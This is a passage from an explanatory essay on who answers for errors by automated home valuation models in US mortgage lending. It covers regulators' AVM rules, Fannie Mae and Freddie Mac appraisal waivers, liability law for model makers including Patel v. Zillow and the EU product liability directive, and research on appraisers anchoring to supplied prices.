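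The agencies replied that Congress had written the law for originators and issuers. They said lenders should be able to get help from their vendors, as they do with other regulations, and may use outside testing firms or a future standards body. But the duty stays with the lender, even if it can see little of how the model works. The agencies generally hold that a bank is as responsible for work it hires out as for work it does itself.

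Outside testers would solve part of the problem. If fifty small banks pool 60 values each, they have 3,000, which is plenty to measure a model's error rate. But the pooled result is an average, and a rural bank needs to know how the model performs in its own county. Lenders also have more choice than an appraiser who must use the tool a client specifies, because they usually pick the vendor and can switch to another. If enough lenders refuse to buy models without proper test results, vendors will have to supply them.

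### The discrimination factor

The agencies added the fifth factor for two reasons. Models learn from past sales, so they can carry old patterns of discrimination into new values. A single model can also process so many valuations that a biased one could do widespread harm. Supporters of AVMs replied that a model isn't given the race of the buyer or the owner and may therefore be fairer than an appraiser. The agencies accepted that AVMs might reduce human bias but decided that lenders still had to check the models for bias.

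This factor requires lenders to maintain controls aimed at discrimination laws that already apply to them, chiefly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, without adding a new definition of discrimination. Its practical demands therefore depend on how regulators and courts interpret those laws. The most important question is how they treat disparate impact, meaning a practice that treats everyone alike on paper but has worse results for a protected group, because a model that does not use race as an input can hardly discriminate in any other way. One commenter asked the agencies to write disparate impact into the rule as part of the baseline, but the agencies referred only to "applicable nondiscrimination laws." If regulators stop treating disparate impact as unlawful, lenders will have much less to test for, even though the wording of the factor will be the same.

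### Where the AVM rule stops and USPAP begins

The agencies left out AVMs that a licensed appraiser uses in developing an appraisal. They reasoned that USPAP already requires appraisers to produce credible results, and that a lender could hardly run quality control on the tools of every independent appraiser it works with. They also said that an appraiser's conclusion must be independently supportable and must not rely on an AVM to determine the value. That is a little stricter than the Appraisal Standards Board's 1998 opinion, which let appraisers use a credible AVM output as a basis for an appraisal.

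The agencies did include AVMs used in evaluations, because the people who prepare evaluations needn't follow USPAP and rely on AVMs more heavily than appraisers do. This division is fairly sensible, though it has some gaps.

| Use of a model | AVM rule | USPAP |
|---|---|---|
| Lender uses an AVM to approve a loan on the borrower's main home | Yes | No |
| Unlicensed bank employee uses an AVM in an evaluation | Yes | No |
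| Fannie Mae uses an AVM to decide whether to waive an appraisal | Yes | No |
| Licensed appraiser uses an AVM in an appraisal | No | Yes |
| Lender's software checks a finished appraisal | No | No |
| Bank tracks the value of houses behind its existing loans | No | No |
| Lender uses an AVM to approve a loan on a vacation home | No | No |

For the cases in the last three rows, banks must still lend safely and obey the discrimination laws, but nobody has a specific duty to check the quality of the model.

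The software that checks finished appraisals matters most. The agencies left it out because the appraisal sets the value and the review only checks it. Some commenters objected that a bad review model would apply inconsistent standards or miss discriminatory appraisals. Their objection has merit because a review can affect the value indirectly. If a model wrongly flags an appraisal as too high, the lender may ask the appraiser to reconsider, and the appraiser may lower the figure. The appraiser then answers to the state board for a value that an untested model helped to set.

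The fourth row has another gap. The AVM rule doesn't require the lender to look for a common error when many appraisers share a faulty tool. One commenter added that the better AVMs often cost too much for appraisers, so the models not covered by the rule's quality controls may be the weaker ones.

The rule is hard to apply to generative AI. The agencies tell lenders to ask whether a product is automated, whether it is a model, and whether its purpose is to estimate the value of a home securing a mortgage. A general-purpose chatbot is automated, but its makers didn't design it to value houses, so a bank employee who asks it what a house is worth could argue that the rule doesn't apply. That argument is weak because the rule's definition, "any computerized model used" to determine value, is broad. Still, the agencies declined to say whether any particular product counts.

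### Appraisal waivers

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's appraisal waivers are the clearest example of institutions relying on a model's valuation that no one signs. Since 2023 Fannie Mae has also called its waivers "value acceptance," to avoid implying that an appraisal is normally required.

A buyer agrees to pay $500,000 for a house. The lender enters the loan into the automated underwriting system of one of the two companies, with the contract price as the value. (For a refinance, the lender enters its own estimate.) The company runs the figure through its models, which may include an AVM, and offers a waiver if the value falls within its risk limits and the loan meets its other conditions. The lender can accept the waiver or order an appraisal, but not both. Under Freddie Mac's *Automated Collateral Evaluation (ACE) FAQ*, a loan loses its eligibility for the waiver if the lender gets an appraisal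 before delivering the loan.

The companies set their own conditions for which loans qualify, including how large the loan may be relative to the value, and revise them by bulletin. The 2019 threshold of $400,000 does not limit the companies. In 2026 the standard limit for loans they buy on single-unit homes is $832,750, according to Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025).

An accepted waiver also protects the lender when it sells the loan. A lender normally promises the buyer of a loan that the house is worth what the file says, is in acceptable condition and could be sold. If the promise is false, the buyer can make the lender take the loan back. When a waiver has been accepted, Freddie Mac agrees in *Seller representations and warranties regarding the Mortgaged Premises* (2018) to accept the lender's value and not to demand repurchase over value, condition or marketability. A lender with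 an appraisal can get a release too, but Freddie Mac's *Collateral Representation and Warranty Relief with an Appraisal* limits it to single-unit homes, excludes manufactured houses, and requires an appraisal dated no more than 120 days before the borrower signs the note.

Under the AVM rule, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, not the lender, is responsible for the quality of the model behind a waiver. Commenters had pointed out that lenders couldn't test these models because the companies keep their data and methods private. The company that runs the model also decides on the waiver and takes the risk on value, so it meets both conditions for holding an institution responsible.

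It is much less clear who could explain the value to anyone. The agencies say that a lender in this position offers an estimate but does not determine the value. Freddie Mac forbids the lender to say that Freddie Mac has reviewed the property or obtained a valuation of it. So a family can buy a $500,000 house with a loan based on the price they agreed to pay, without any professional having given an opinion that the house is worth that much. The family may also never see the figure that the company's model produced. One commenter argued that they should, but the agencies said that was outside the scope of the rule. The existing law on copies of valuations does not require a lender to obtain them from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

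Nobody may have looked at the foundation either. Freddie Mac tightened its rules on this in 2025. According to Pennymac's *Freddie Mac Bulletin 2025-1* (2025), a mortgage company's summary, minor problems such as small cracks in windows don't rule out a waiver. If the roof is actively leaking or the foundation is failing, the lender needs an appraisal or a property data report, for which somebody visits the house and records its condition. This helps only when the lender knows about the damage. If nobody visits, the lender doesn't find out and still gets the release.

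### Who loses when the model is wrong

The view assumes that the institution relying on the model will bear the consequences of the model's mistakes. A bank that keeps its loans generally does, but a lender that sells them often doesn't. To explain why they covered issuers as well as lenders, the agencies cited the official inquiry into the 2008 crisis, which found that mortgage buyers had lowered their standards and lenders had stopped caring about the quality of loans they could resell. The release that comes with a waiver gives a lender a similar reason not to care whether the property's value is accurate, and the release is safe only as long as the company's model catches inflated figures.

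The loss can also reach parties other than the lender. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee payments to the investors who buy their securities, and they must buy defaulted loans back out of the pools. Both companies have federal support, so taxpayers could bear some of the loss. One commenter called this concentration of valuation risk a threat to the whole housing finance system. The appraisers' groups that wrote to the regulators in September 2026 also cited the cost to taxpayers, though they have a business interest in the issue.

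If a model instead values the $500,000 house at $450,000, the borrower may pay more or get a smaller loan. The lender may lose the customer to a competitor, but the low estimate won't cause it a loss on the house. A lender that controls its model only to protect its own money will therefore look hard for values that are too high and has little reason to look for values that are too low. The first factor in the AVM rule, confidence in the estimates, applies to both errors, so an examiner could insist on tests for both, though the agencies don't say so explicitly.

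### Guidance on model risk and AI

When the agencies declined to set numbers in 2024, they argued in part that detailed guidance already existed, citing the 2010 appraisal guidelines and the bank regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk. In April 2026 three of the six agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which is sound on method. Under it, someone should check a model's design and data before a bank uses it. Afterward the bank should compare the model's results with what happened and keep watching for declining performance. Independent experts should criticize the model and have enough standing to force changes. The regulators also ask banks to consider risk across all their models, since several may depend on the same flawed data.

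The regulators acknowledge that a bank may never get the code, data or method behind a vendor's model. They still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance, monitor its results and have someone inside or outside the bank validate it.

The new guidance has the detail that the binding rule lacks, but it is voluntary. The regulators wrote that it sets no enforceable standards and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and generally leave out smaller ones, even though small banks had told them they needed help. The OCC also withdrew its handbook for examiners on model risk.

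The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators called "novel and rapidly evolving." Banks that use them are supposed to rely on their general risk management to choose suitable controls.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now set rules for lenders' use of AI through their contracts with them. Freddie Mac announced a framework for AI and machine learning in December 2025, which took effect on March 3, 2026. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed on April 8 and took effect 120 days later, in early August. A lender that uses AI on loans for Fannie Mae must have written policies on it, with a named owner who reviews them at least once a year. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must promptly disclose what kinds of AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. It must also hold its vendors and subcontractors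 to rules at least as protective.

Fannie Mae doesn't say whether an independent appraiser counts as a vendor. If an appraiser does, the lender would have to oversee software for which the appraiser is responsible under Advisory Opinion 41. That would be a reasonable result, because the lender, unlike the appraiser, sees enough reports to notice a fault that recurs across them.

Freddie Mac requires more than Fannie Mae. According to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*, it adds specific operational controls, audit standards and an express duty to indemnify, meaning the lender agrees to cover certain losses. Lenders that sell to both companies have to meet the stricter version of each requirement. Freddie Mac expects lenders to take the risk of their models, which is consistent with its waiver program, where it takes the risk of its own.

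These contracts may do more than the regulators' guidance to make lenders careful, because a lender that can't sell its loans to the two companies loses much of its market. But a borrower whose house an AI tool undervalued cannot use Freddie Mac's indemnity clause, because the borrower is not a party to the contract. Freddie Mac, which is a party, has no loss to claim in that case.

### The 2026 order and the argument over thresholds

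President Trump's Executive Order 14393 of March 13, 2026, would push more loans toward this arrangement. It tells the agencies to consider AI valuation tools, fewer appraisals on low-risk loans, simpler qualifications for appraisers, and wider use of appraisals in which the appraiser does not inspect the house in person. The Federal Register text uses the word "consider" throughout, so the order changes no appraisal rule by itself.

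Another part of the order has had less attention from appraisers, although it bears on who answers for a model. The bank regulators are to consider a policy against fines for violations of consumer financial laws unless the violation was willful, knowing or reckless, and to give institutions a chance to find and fix their own mistakes. If the agencies apply such a policy to AVMs, a lender that tested its model badly but in good faith would probably have to correct the problem but pay no fine. That may be reasonable for a paperwork error. But when no one signs the valuation, only the regulator can discipline anybody, so softer enforcement weakens the claim that the institution answers for its model.

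In May several trade groups, including the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), urged the FHFA to carry out the order's appraisal aims (*Joint Letter to FHFA*, 2026). In August ICBA, the American Bankers Association and the Housing Policy Council sent the bank regulators the letter asking for the $625,000 appraisal threshold.

A bank might keep a $410,000 loan on the $500,000 house because the loan doesn't qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Today the bank needs an appraisal signed by a licensed appraiser. If the threshold rose to $625,000, the bank could instead use an evaluation prepared by an employee with the help of an AVM. The AVM rule would apply to the model, the bank would answer to its examiner, and the state board would have no role. Each increase in the threshold moves loans from the first view of responsibility to the second. The change would matter most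 for loans like this one, which the two companies won't buy.

The bankers also asked to use automated tools for the primary review of appraisals without their regulator's prior approval. Under the conditions ICBA (2026) attaches to the two requests, banks would still have to do evaluations below the new threshold, and those using automated review would keep up model risk management and validation. Existing rules would do little to enforce the second condition, because the AVM rule doesn't cover models that only review a finished appraisal, and the 2026 model risk guidance is voluntary and aimed at the largest banks. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the bankers want the 2010 appraisal guidelines aligned with that same guidance. If the agencies grant the request on automated review, they could close the gap by extending the AVM rule to review tools at the same time.

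In their reply of September 1, the Appraisal Institute and four other appraisers' organizations accepted AVMs and evaluations for lower-risk loans but argued that being faster and cheaper doesn't make a method preferable. Their best example was rural property. A farm may have water rights, a conservation easement, income from crops and almost no comparable sales nearby, and a model trained on houses will handle it badly. The groups also pointed out that bank employees who prepare evaluations may have an interest in the loan going through. Their request for evidence before another increase in the threshold is fair, since the bankers are proposing the change.

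The groups believe an appraisal should be the only way to express an opinion of value. If the agencies won't agree to that, the groups would like appraisers who prepare evaluations to be exempt from USPAP so that those appraisers can compete on price. A licensed person would then produce a value without the standards that state boards enforce. This fits poorly with the groups' other proposals, since the letter complains about bank employees doing more or less the same thing.

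Abroad, the surveyors' body RICS answered the order by stressing independence and professional accountability, and offered its international experience as a model for reform.

The agencies have moved more slowly than the lobbyists. In July the law firm Baker Donelson wrote in *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Is Now Law* that it expected changes to collateral valuation within weeks. The agencies do not appear to have proposed a new threshold by early December. On November 25 they announced only the yearly adjustment to the separate, much smaller exemption for higher-priced mortgages.

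In the housing law that Baker Donelson describes, Congress required federal agencies to set up processes that let borrowers request a reconsideration of value on federally backed mortgages, including those that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy. Most large lenders already had such a process. If the home was appraised, the appraiser may have to review the comparable sales again. A borrower whose loan went through on an appraisal waiver could also ask, but there would be no appraiser's opinion of value to reconsider.

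## The view that the maker of the model should answer

An appraiser can reject a model's output and a lender can stop using the model, but only the company that built it can repair it. For this reason, some commenters on the AVM rule wanted the duties to fall on developers and vendors. Their argument is strong for some kinds of error and weak for others, and American law currently gives it little effect.

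### What the maker can do that nobody else can

The maker knows what data the model learned from, which features of a house it ignores and how it performed in tests. A lender sees a description of these things and the values the model produces. The maker may also hear from every customer, so it can recognize a recurring fault that each of two hundred banks might mistake for bad luck. Once the maker corrects the fault, all two hundred banks get the correction.

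Economists who study accident law have a general argument for making the vendor pay. They would charge a loss to the party that can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will then compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the loss. Suppose a model counts finished basements as full living space, and the inflated values cost its 200 lenders $300,000 a year in total. The vendor could find and fix the fault for $40,000. Each lender loses only $1,500 a year and would have to spend $5,000 on tests to find the fault, so a sensible lender doesn't test. The loss therefore continues indefinitely if the lenders bear it, whereas a vendor that had to bear it would spend $40,000 to save $300,000 a year.

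In principle, the lenders could get the same result by contract, paying a little more for a model with a guarantee. But lenders who don't know about the fault have no reason to ask for one, and the homeowner, who may also lose money, has no part in the negotiation.

The maker isn't always the one who can prevent the error most cheaply. Somebody has to visit the house to find a cracked foundation, for example. Generative AI is an even harder case. A company that trains a chatbot can reduce how often the chatbot invents figures, but the company can't find out what a garage adds to prices in one suburb, whereas an appraiser with access to local sales can. The argument is strongest when the program was built to value houses and the same error recurs across many of them.

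The maker of the model can answer for a value in two of the four ways, by paying damages and by bearing the loss. It can explain how the model works but not why a particular house it has never seen is worth $500,000, and it has no license for a state board to revoke.

### Why lawsuits seldom reach the maker

Lenders buy valuations from vendors under software contracts, which commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap the vendor's liability. If the cap is one year's fees of $20,000 and a faulty model costs the lender $400,000, the lender can recover at most $20,000. A lender with bargaining power can ask for better terms, such as a guarantee that the model's forecast standard deviation will stay below 10%, but a small bank usually takes the standard contract.

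Borrowers and sellers have no contract with the vendor, so they would have to sue under tort law, which covers wrongs outside contract. Product liability makes manufacturers pay people hurt by defective goods, but it is unclear whether an online valuation service is a product. McCarty (2026) notes in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* that software sold as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products.

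Even if the model counts as a product, most American courts apply the economic loss rule, which bars damages for purely financial loss in most negligence and product claims. If a defective heater burns a house down, the owner can recover the value of the house from the manufacturer. But if a defective model values the house $50,000 too low and the owner sells for less, the loss is purely financial, and the owner usually recovers nothing.

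The rule exists because courts sensibly worry about where such claims would stop. A low figure could cost money to the seller, the seller's agent and the neighbors whose houses are later compared with that sale. Many states make an exception for negligent misrepresentation, which lets people recover financial losses from a business that carelessly gave them false information to use in a transaction. The exception generally protects only the people the business meant to guide. A lender that bought the estimate might qualify, if its contract doesn't rule the claim out, but a seller whose buyer saw the figure and backed out probably would not.

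### *Patel v. Zillow*

The best-known American case on the subject concerns the Zestimate, a value that the property website Zillow publishes for about 100 million properties. Zillow's program calculates it from public data such as location, tax assessments, room counts and recent sales nearby, and nobody inspects the building. At the time of the case, Zillow reported a median error of under 6%, and errors of more than 20% in about 15% of sales. If errors followed a bell curve with a median size of 6%, only about 2.5% of them would exceed 20%, so someone who saw only the median would badly underestimate how often large errors occurred.

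Illinois property owners sued Zillow because its automated home value estimates, called Zestimates, were below their asking prices. Vipul Patel was asking $1.495 million for a home that Zillow put at $1,333,350, and he blamed the estimate for scaring buyers away. Another property was listed at $1.995 million with a Zestimate of $1,168,725. Zillow refused to raise the figures or take them down. The owners argued that a Zestimate was an appraisal, which Illinois forbids anyone to perform without a license, and that publishing inaccurate ones was a deceptive trade practice. A federal trial court dismissed all their claims, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit affirmed in 2019.

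The licensing claim failed because the Illinois statute doesn't let private citizens sue. Unlicensed appraisal is a misdemeanor the first time and a felony after that, and the state regulator can fine offenders up to $25,000 per appraisal and order them to stop. The judges saw no need to create a private right to sue when the existing penalties were so stiff. The trial judge had also ruled that an automated valuation model is not an appraisal under Illinois law, but the appeals court said it need not consider that question, which left open whether a state regulator could treat the maker of a model as an unlicensed appraiser. If it could, the penalties would be absurd, because the legislature wrote them for people who value one house at a time. The maximum fine for valuing 10,000 houses would be $250 million.

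On the trade practices claim, the court held that the Illinois statute covers statements of fact and that a Zestimate, whose name marks it as an estimate, is an opinion. The figures were still opinions even though Zillow refused to change them on request. The judges also argued that letting owners have low estimates removed would make the estimates less accurate overall. The errors in owners' favor would remain with nothing to offset them, so buyers would see values that were too high on average.

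That argument is right about owners who only want a higher number. It is less convincing for an owner whose public record shows two bedrooms instead of four, because correcting the record and rerunning the model would improve the estimate. Even then the judges have a point, since owners would mostly report the mistakes that lower their values. A maker that wanted accurate records and unbiased values would have to look for the mistakes that raise values as well as those that lower them.

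The court did not decide whether a model's maker owes anything to someone who relied on its valuation. The plaintiffs were owners unhappy with a published valuation, not lenders suing over a loan, and one of their claims failed partly because they weren't buying real estate. The appeals court also did not rule on the constitutional defense in Zillow's motion to dismiss (2017), which argued that the First Amendment protects a Zestimate as opinion and that an order against publishing one would be unlawful censorship in advance.

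Sellers have also lost elsewhere. Goldman, in *Another Failed Legal Challenge to Zillow's Zestimate*, describes *EJ MGT v. Zillow*, a 2019 federal case in New Jersey. The claims of fraud and product disparagement failed because the estimates were opinions. A claim that Zillow had interfered with a sale failed partly because the plaintiff couldn't name a buyer who had been put off. Goldman, a law professor, treats Zestimates "as entertainment more than truth," but suggests that Zillow could do more to explain their weaknesses.

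A lender can't treat the values it buys as entertainment, and the opinion defense protects a vendor less well against a lender. A single value of $500,000 is an opinion, but a forecast standard deviation (FSD) of 10% is a statement about how the model performed on past sales, which anyone with the sale prices can check. A vendor that knowingly published a false error rate would have trouble defending it as an opinion. Lenders may therefore have a legal claim where the Illinois owners had none, though only over the model's general accuracy and not over the value of one house.

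### What Europe's new law covers

European legislators have removed most of these obstacles but kept the one that matters most for valuations. The European Union's 2024 directive on liability for defective products, which member states must write into their own law, applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

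Under the directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and an AI developer counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects introduced by its own later updates, and no contract can limit its liability to the injured person.

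These rules would be a great help against the maker of a valuation model, but the directive compensates only for death and injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data that nobody uses professionally. Neither purely financial loss nor discrimination is enough to trigger liability. A family that overpays by $45,000 because of a bad estimate has lost only money, so it has no claim under the directive. A bank has none either, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, which is hard to apply to a price. And since it does not treat information as a product, a maker could argue that the estimate falls outside the law even though the program that produced it is covered.

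The directive leaves other national compensation laws in place, so a European seller may still have a claim under them. American reformers can use the directive more for its ideas about evidence and contracts than as a remedy for bad valuations.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, lists "financial or reputational injury" among the harms for which a developer could be liable. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include any automated valuation model, even a plain regression. A claimant could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect. Terms that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit the developer's liability would be unenforceable.

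Suppose the bill passes and a seller accepts $455,000 for a house worth $500,000 because a model undervalued it. She would have to show that the developer designed the model carelessly, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the design caused her loss. One error of that size wouldn't be enough to prove any of this, and the developer probably holds the other valuations and sale prices she would need. The bill lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, but models without defects also make ordinary valuation errors. The bill has no equivalent of Europe's presumption for technically difficult cases. A claim that the developer failed to warn her might be easier to prove, for example if it had advertised the model's median error but not disclosed how often the model missed by more than 20%.

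Under the bill, a deployer, such as an appraiser or lender using someone else's model, would also be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the model or deliberately misused it. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. A company that builds a model for its own use counts as a developer, which would seem to include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the models behind their appraisal waivers. It is less clear whether a bank could sue. The definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section on who may bring a case mentions only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers.

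Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee. Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation. The *AI LEAD Act* page on wtfvote.us, another tracker, lists the referral as the latest action. The sponsors emphasized protecting children online in the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, so the effect on mortgage software may be largely accidental.

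More proposals appeared in the fall of 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue the company behind an AI system, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as draft legislation. It could help an undervalued seller if its final text covers financial loss. Two other proposals address different dangers. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's proposal would make AI developers and operators liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Senators are also negotiating a duty of care, which Rozen (2026) describes as concerned with catastrophic risks in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

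### Testing the model before anyone relies on it

Several commenters on the AVM rule wanted to deal with bad models earlier, through independent testing. In the Federal Register, the agencies describe calls for a standards organization for AVMs and for a separate nonprofit to test models for accuracy and racial bias. One commenter wanted an equivalent of USPAP for models, with set definitions, minimum reporting and required certifications. Others suggested that regulators supervise the vendors directly, as service providers to banks.

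A testing body could run the same kind of test on recent sales as a careful lender, but for every vendor, and publish the errors by county and type of house. A rural bank could then see how accurate a model is on farmhouses without buying its own appraisals. If the standards included a certification, a named person at the vendor might sign a statement about the model, as an appraiser signs one about a house.

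Some commenters saw no need for this. One said that testing was already cheap and available from independent firms. Another said that vendors already answered long questionnaires from lenders, usually once or twice a year, about how their models worked and how accurate they were. The second comment partly supports a common test, since each vendor must be giving many lenders roughly the same answers.

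The agencies let lenders use independent bodies that certify models, but refused to create a safe harbor because Congress hadn't provided for one. Under a safe harbor, a lender using a certified model would automatically comply with the rule. Under existing safety standards, a lender shouldn't rely only on a vendor's account of its own tests, but it doesn't have to repeat them if it has a sound way to judge whether they are good enough. A certificate from an independent body would therefore help a lender show that it had met its duty, without moving that duty to the vendor.

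The refusal gives small lenders less reason to pay for certified models, since a certificate doesn't protect them. But a lender with full protection would have little reason to check whether a certified model was failing in its own county. A compromise would be to excuse the lender from testing a certified model's general accuracy but still require it to report bad values and to use the model only for the kinds of property the tests covered.

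Such a body would need money, and the obvious source is vendors, which would give it a reason to be lenient. It would also need data, and it would have to retest models after updates, since an old certificate is weak evidence about a retrained model. Commenters asked the agencies to release loan-level records from the Uniform Appraisal Dataset, the standard form in which lenders submit appraisals to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so that outsiders could test models and look for less discriminatory ones.

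### Misuse, prices and withdrawal

Vendors can object that their customers cause many of the errors, and it seems unfair to hold the vendor responsible when a bank uses a model built for subdivisions to value a ranch. But the vendor can foresee much of this misuse, and it can program the model to return no value when a property is too unusual or the data too thin. That is probably cheaper than teaching every loan officer when to distrust the model's estimate. The Senate bill would make the developer answer for a dangerous defect even when someone misuses the product in a reasonably foreseeable way.

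Appraisers and lenders may also check less if somebody else pays for the errors. The European directive partly addresses this by letting a court reduce the award when the injured person was also at fault. An American law could likewise let a court reduce the award to a lender that ignored a warning, without changing the appraiser's duties to the state board.

The objection about price is more serious, and its force depends on what the maker has to pay for. If a model has a forecast standard deviation of 10%, its errors follow a bell curve, and the houses are worth $500,000, about 16% of its values will be more than $50,000 too high. A maker that had to pay for every dollar above that margin would owe about $4,200 per valuation on average. If only one in a hundred of those excesses cost anybody money, the average would still be about $42. A vendor charging $20 per valuation would have to roughly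 triple its price or stop selling.

A maker could answer only for carelessness, or for a model that does worse than its published error rate, rather than for every miss. A vendor that publishes an accurate forecast standard deviation (FSD) would then owe nothing for ordinary misses, which lenders already expect and can allow for by lending less against the house. The price would rise by the cost of better testing and some insurance. The Senate bill's claims for careless design and broken promises come close to this rule, though its separate claim for dangerous defects doesn't depend on carelessness.

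Some makers might still leave the market, probably the small ones first. When a small software company's program is built into a larger product, the European directive lets the product's manufacturer agree not to seek repayment from the company. The injured person keeps the right to full compensation. A similar arrangement would suit a start-up whose model runs inside a big vendor's platform.

Rural lending would suffer most if makers withdrew their models. Commenters on the AVM rule warned that compliance costs could push community banks back to appraisals and discourage rural mortgages, and the cost of lawsuits might likewise lead makers to stop offering values in rural areas. Borrowers would then pay for an appraisal, typically several hundred dollars, or wait longer for one. Some would get a more accurate valuation than the model could give, but owners of ordinary houses in small towns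 might pay extra for one no better than the model's.

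## Whether a signer can check a model's work

Even people who would hold a model's developer liable for its errors expect the appraiser who signs to catch some of them. Lenders expect this too, since they treat the signature as evidence that a competent person formed the opinion of value or at least tested it. When a model has supplied part of the opinion, the signature can mislead lenders in two ways. The appraiser may have accepted a figure that she could have found to be wrong, or she may have lacked the time, data or access to the model that she needed to check it. If a state board punishes an appraiser who could have checked, other appraisers may start to check, but punishing one who couldn't have checked doesn't give others the means to do so.

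Psychologists study deference as automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen, even if the number came from spinning a wheel.

### How a supplied price moves a valuation

In 1987, Northcraft and Neale of the University of Arizona had real estate agents and business students tour a house and estimate its value. Everyone received the same information packet except for the listing price. According to Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, the researchers set that price well above the appraised value for some participants and well below it for others. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, call the anchoring effect in this study particularly impressive because participants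 had just seen the house and had plenty of other evidence.

Researchers measure the effect with an anchoring index:

index = (difference between the groups' average valuations) / (difference between the prices they saw)

On a scale where 0% means ignoring the listing price and 100% means adopting it, the agents scored 41% and the students 48%, according to A Learning Day's *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012), a blog post on Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A listing price $20,000 higher raised the agents' valuations by about $8,200 on average. The students conceded that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents said it had no effect (81%, according to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand finance site). Many of these agents could have certified in good faith, as an appraiser must, that the opinion was their own, and been wrong.

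They were agents, though, and didn't have to assemble comparable sales and defend them in writing. Later work also raises doubts about the size of such effects. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 replication of a different anchoring experiment that found a shift of about 3.4% in people's bids, compared with the 31% originally reported. The smaller shift couldn't be distinguished from no effect. Large replications keep finding that people move toward the anchor, so the dispute is about how far they move.

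In a newer experiment that comes closer to appraisal, Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (*The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, 2026) asked 170 Polish property professionals, 77 of them licensed valuers, to value an apartment from a written description. Five experts who saw no price had valued it at 217,000 zloty on average. Each participant's description ended with a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000 zloty. Those who saw the low price gave an average of 195,882 zloty, and those who saw the high one gave 267,508. The anchoring index, which is the difference between these averages divided by the difference between the proposed prices, was 71,626 / 156,000, or 46%.

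If appraisers responded to a model's value in the same way, a lender could easily miss the effect. Suppose an appraiser's own research supports a value of $500,000 for the house with the garage, and a model's estimate is $450,000. Moving 46% of the way toward the model's estimate would take her to $477,000. If the lender then checked her appraisal against a similar model, it would find a gap of $27,000 instead of the $50,000 gap her independent opinion would have produced, and it might take the closer agreement as reassurance.

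Two features of the Polish experiment weaken that inference. The description gave no location, so participants couldn't look up sales, and with so little information it was sensible to give a proposed price some weight. The researchers also concluded that experience gave no protection, but their test could easily have missed a protective effect. They pooled both price groups and looked for a correlation between experience and valuation error, counting overvaluations as positive and undervaluations as negative. If the two prices had misled beginners equally in opposite directions, the beginners' average error would have been much the same as that of experienced valuers who ignored the price. The errors of people with five years' experience or less were more spread out, as one would expect if experience did help.

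Working appraisers have shown something similar on a real house. Diaz and Hansz (2010), in *A Taxonomic Field Investigation into Induced Bias in Residential Real Estate Appraisals*, describe a homeowner in Arlington, Texas, who hired six local appraisers in three pairs. One appraiser in each pair heard only that the owner needed a value for making decisions. The other heard that the owner needed at least $150,000 to get a home equity loan. The appraisers in each pair inspected the house a day apart.

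| Inspection | Appraiser given no target | Appraiser told of the $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | $128,000 | $156,000 |
| December 2003 | $124,000 | $150,000 |
| March 2004 | $137,000 | $150,000 |

Six appraisers are a small sample, and the target came with pressure to please a client, which a model's estimate usually doesn't. But in the first pair, the appraiser with no target used sales between $123,900 and $150,000, while the appraiser with a target used sales between $150,500 and $165,500. Both chose real sales and valued the property within their range, so a reviewer who read either report alone could have found it well supported. Genuine sales in a workfile don't prove that the appraiser chose them before settling on a value.

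One explanation, from Chapman and Johnson, is that a number makes people think of whatever fits it, so a high figure brings the new kitchen to mind and a low one the noisy road. Valuers may also think of sales that fit a number. *Accuracy of Households' Dwelling Valuations, Housing Demand and Mortgage Decisions* summarizes research by Gallimore, which found that residential valuers tend to form an early judgment and then look for evidence to justify it. An AI tool that proposes a value with five supporting sales gives them that evidence without a search.

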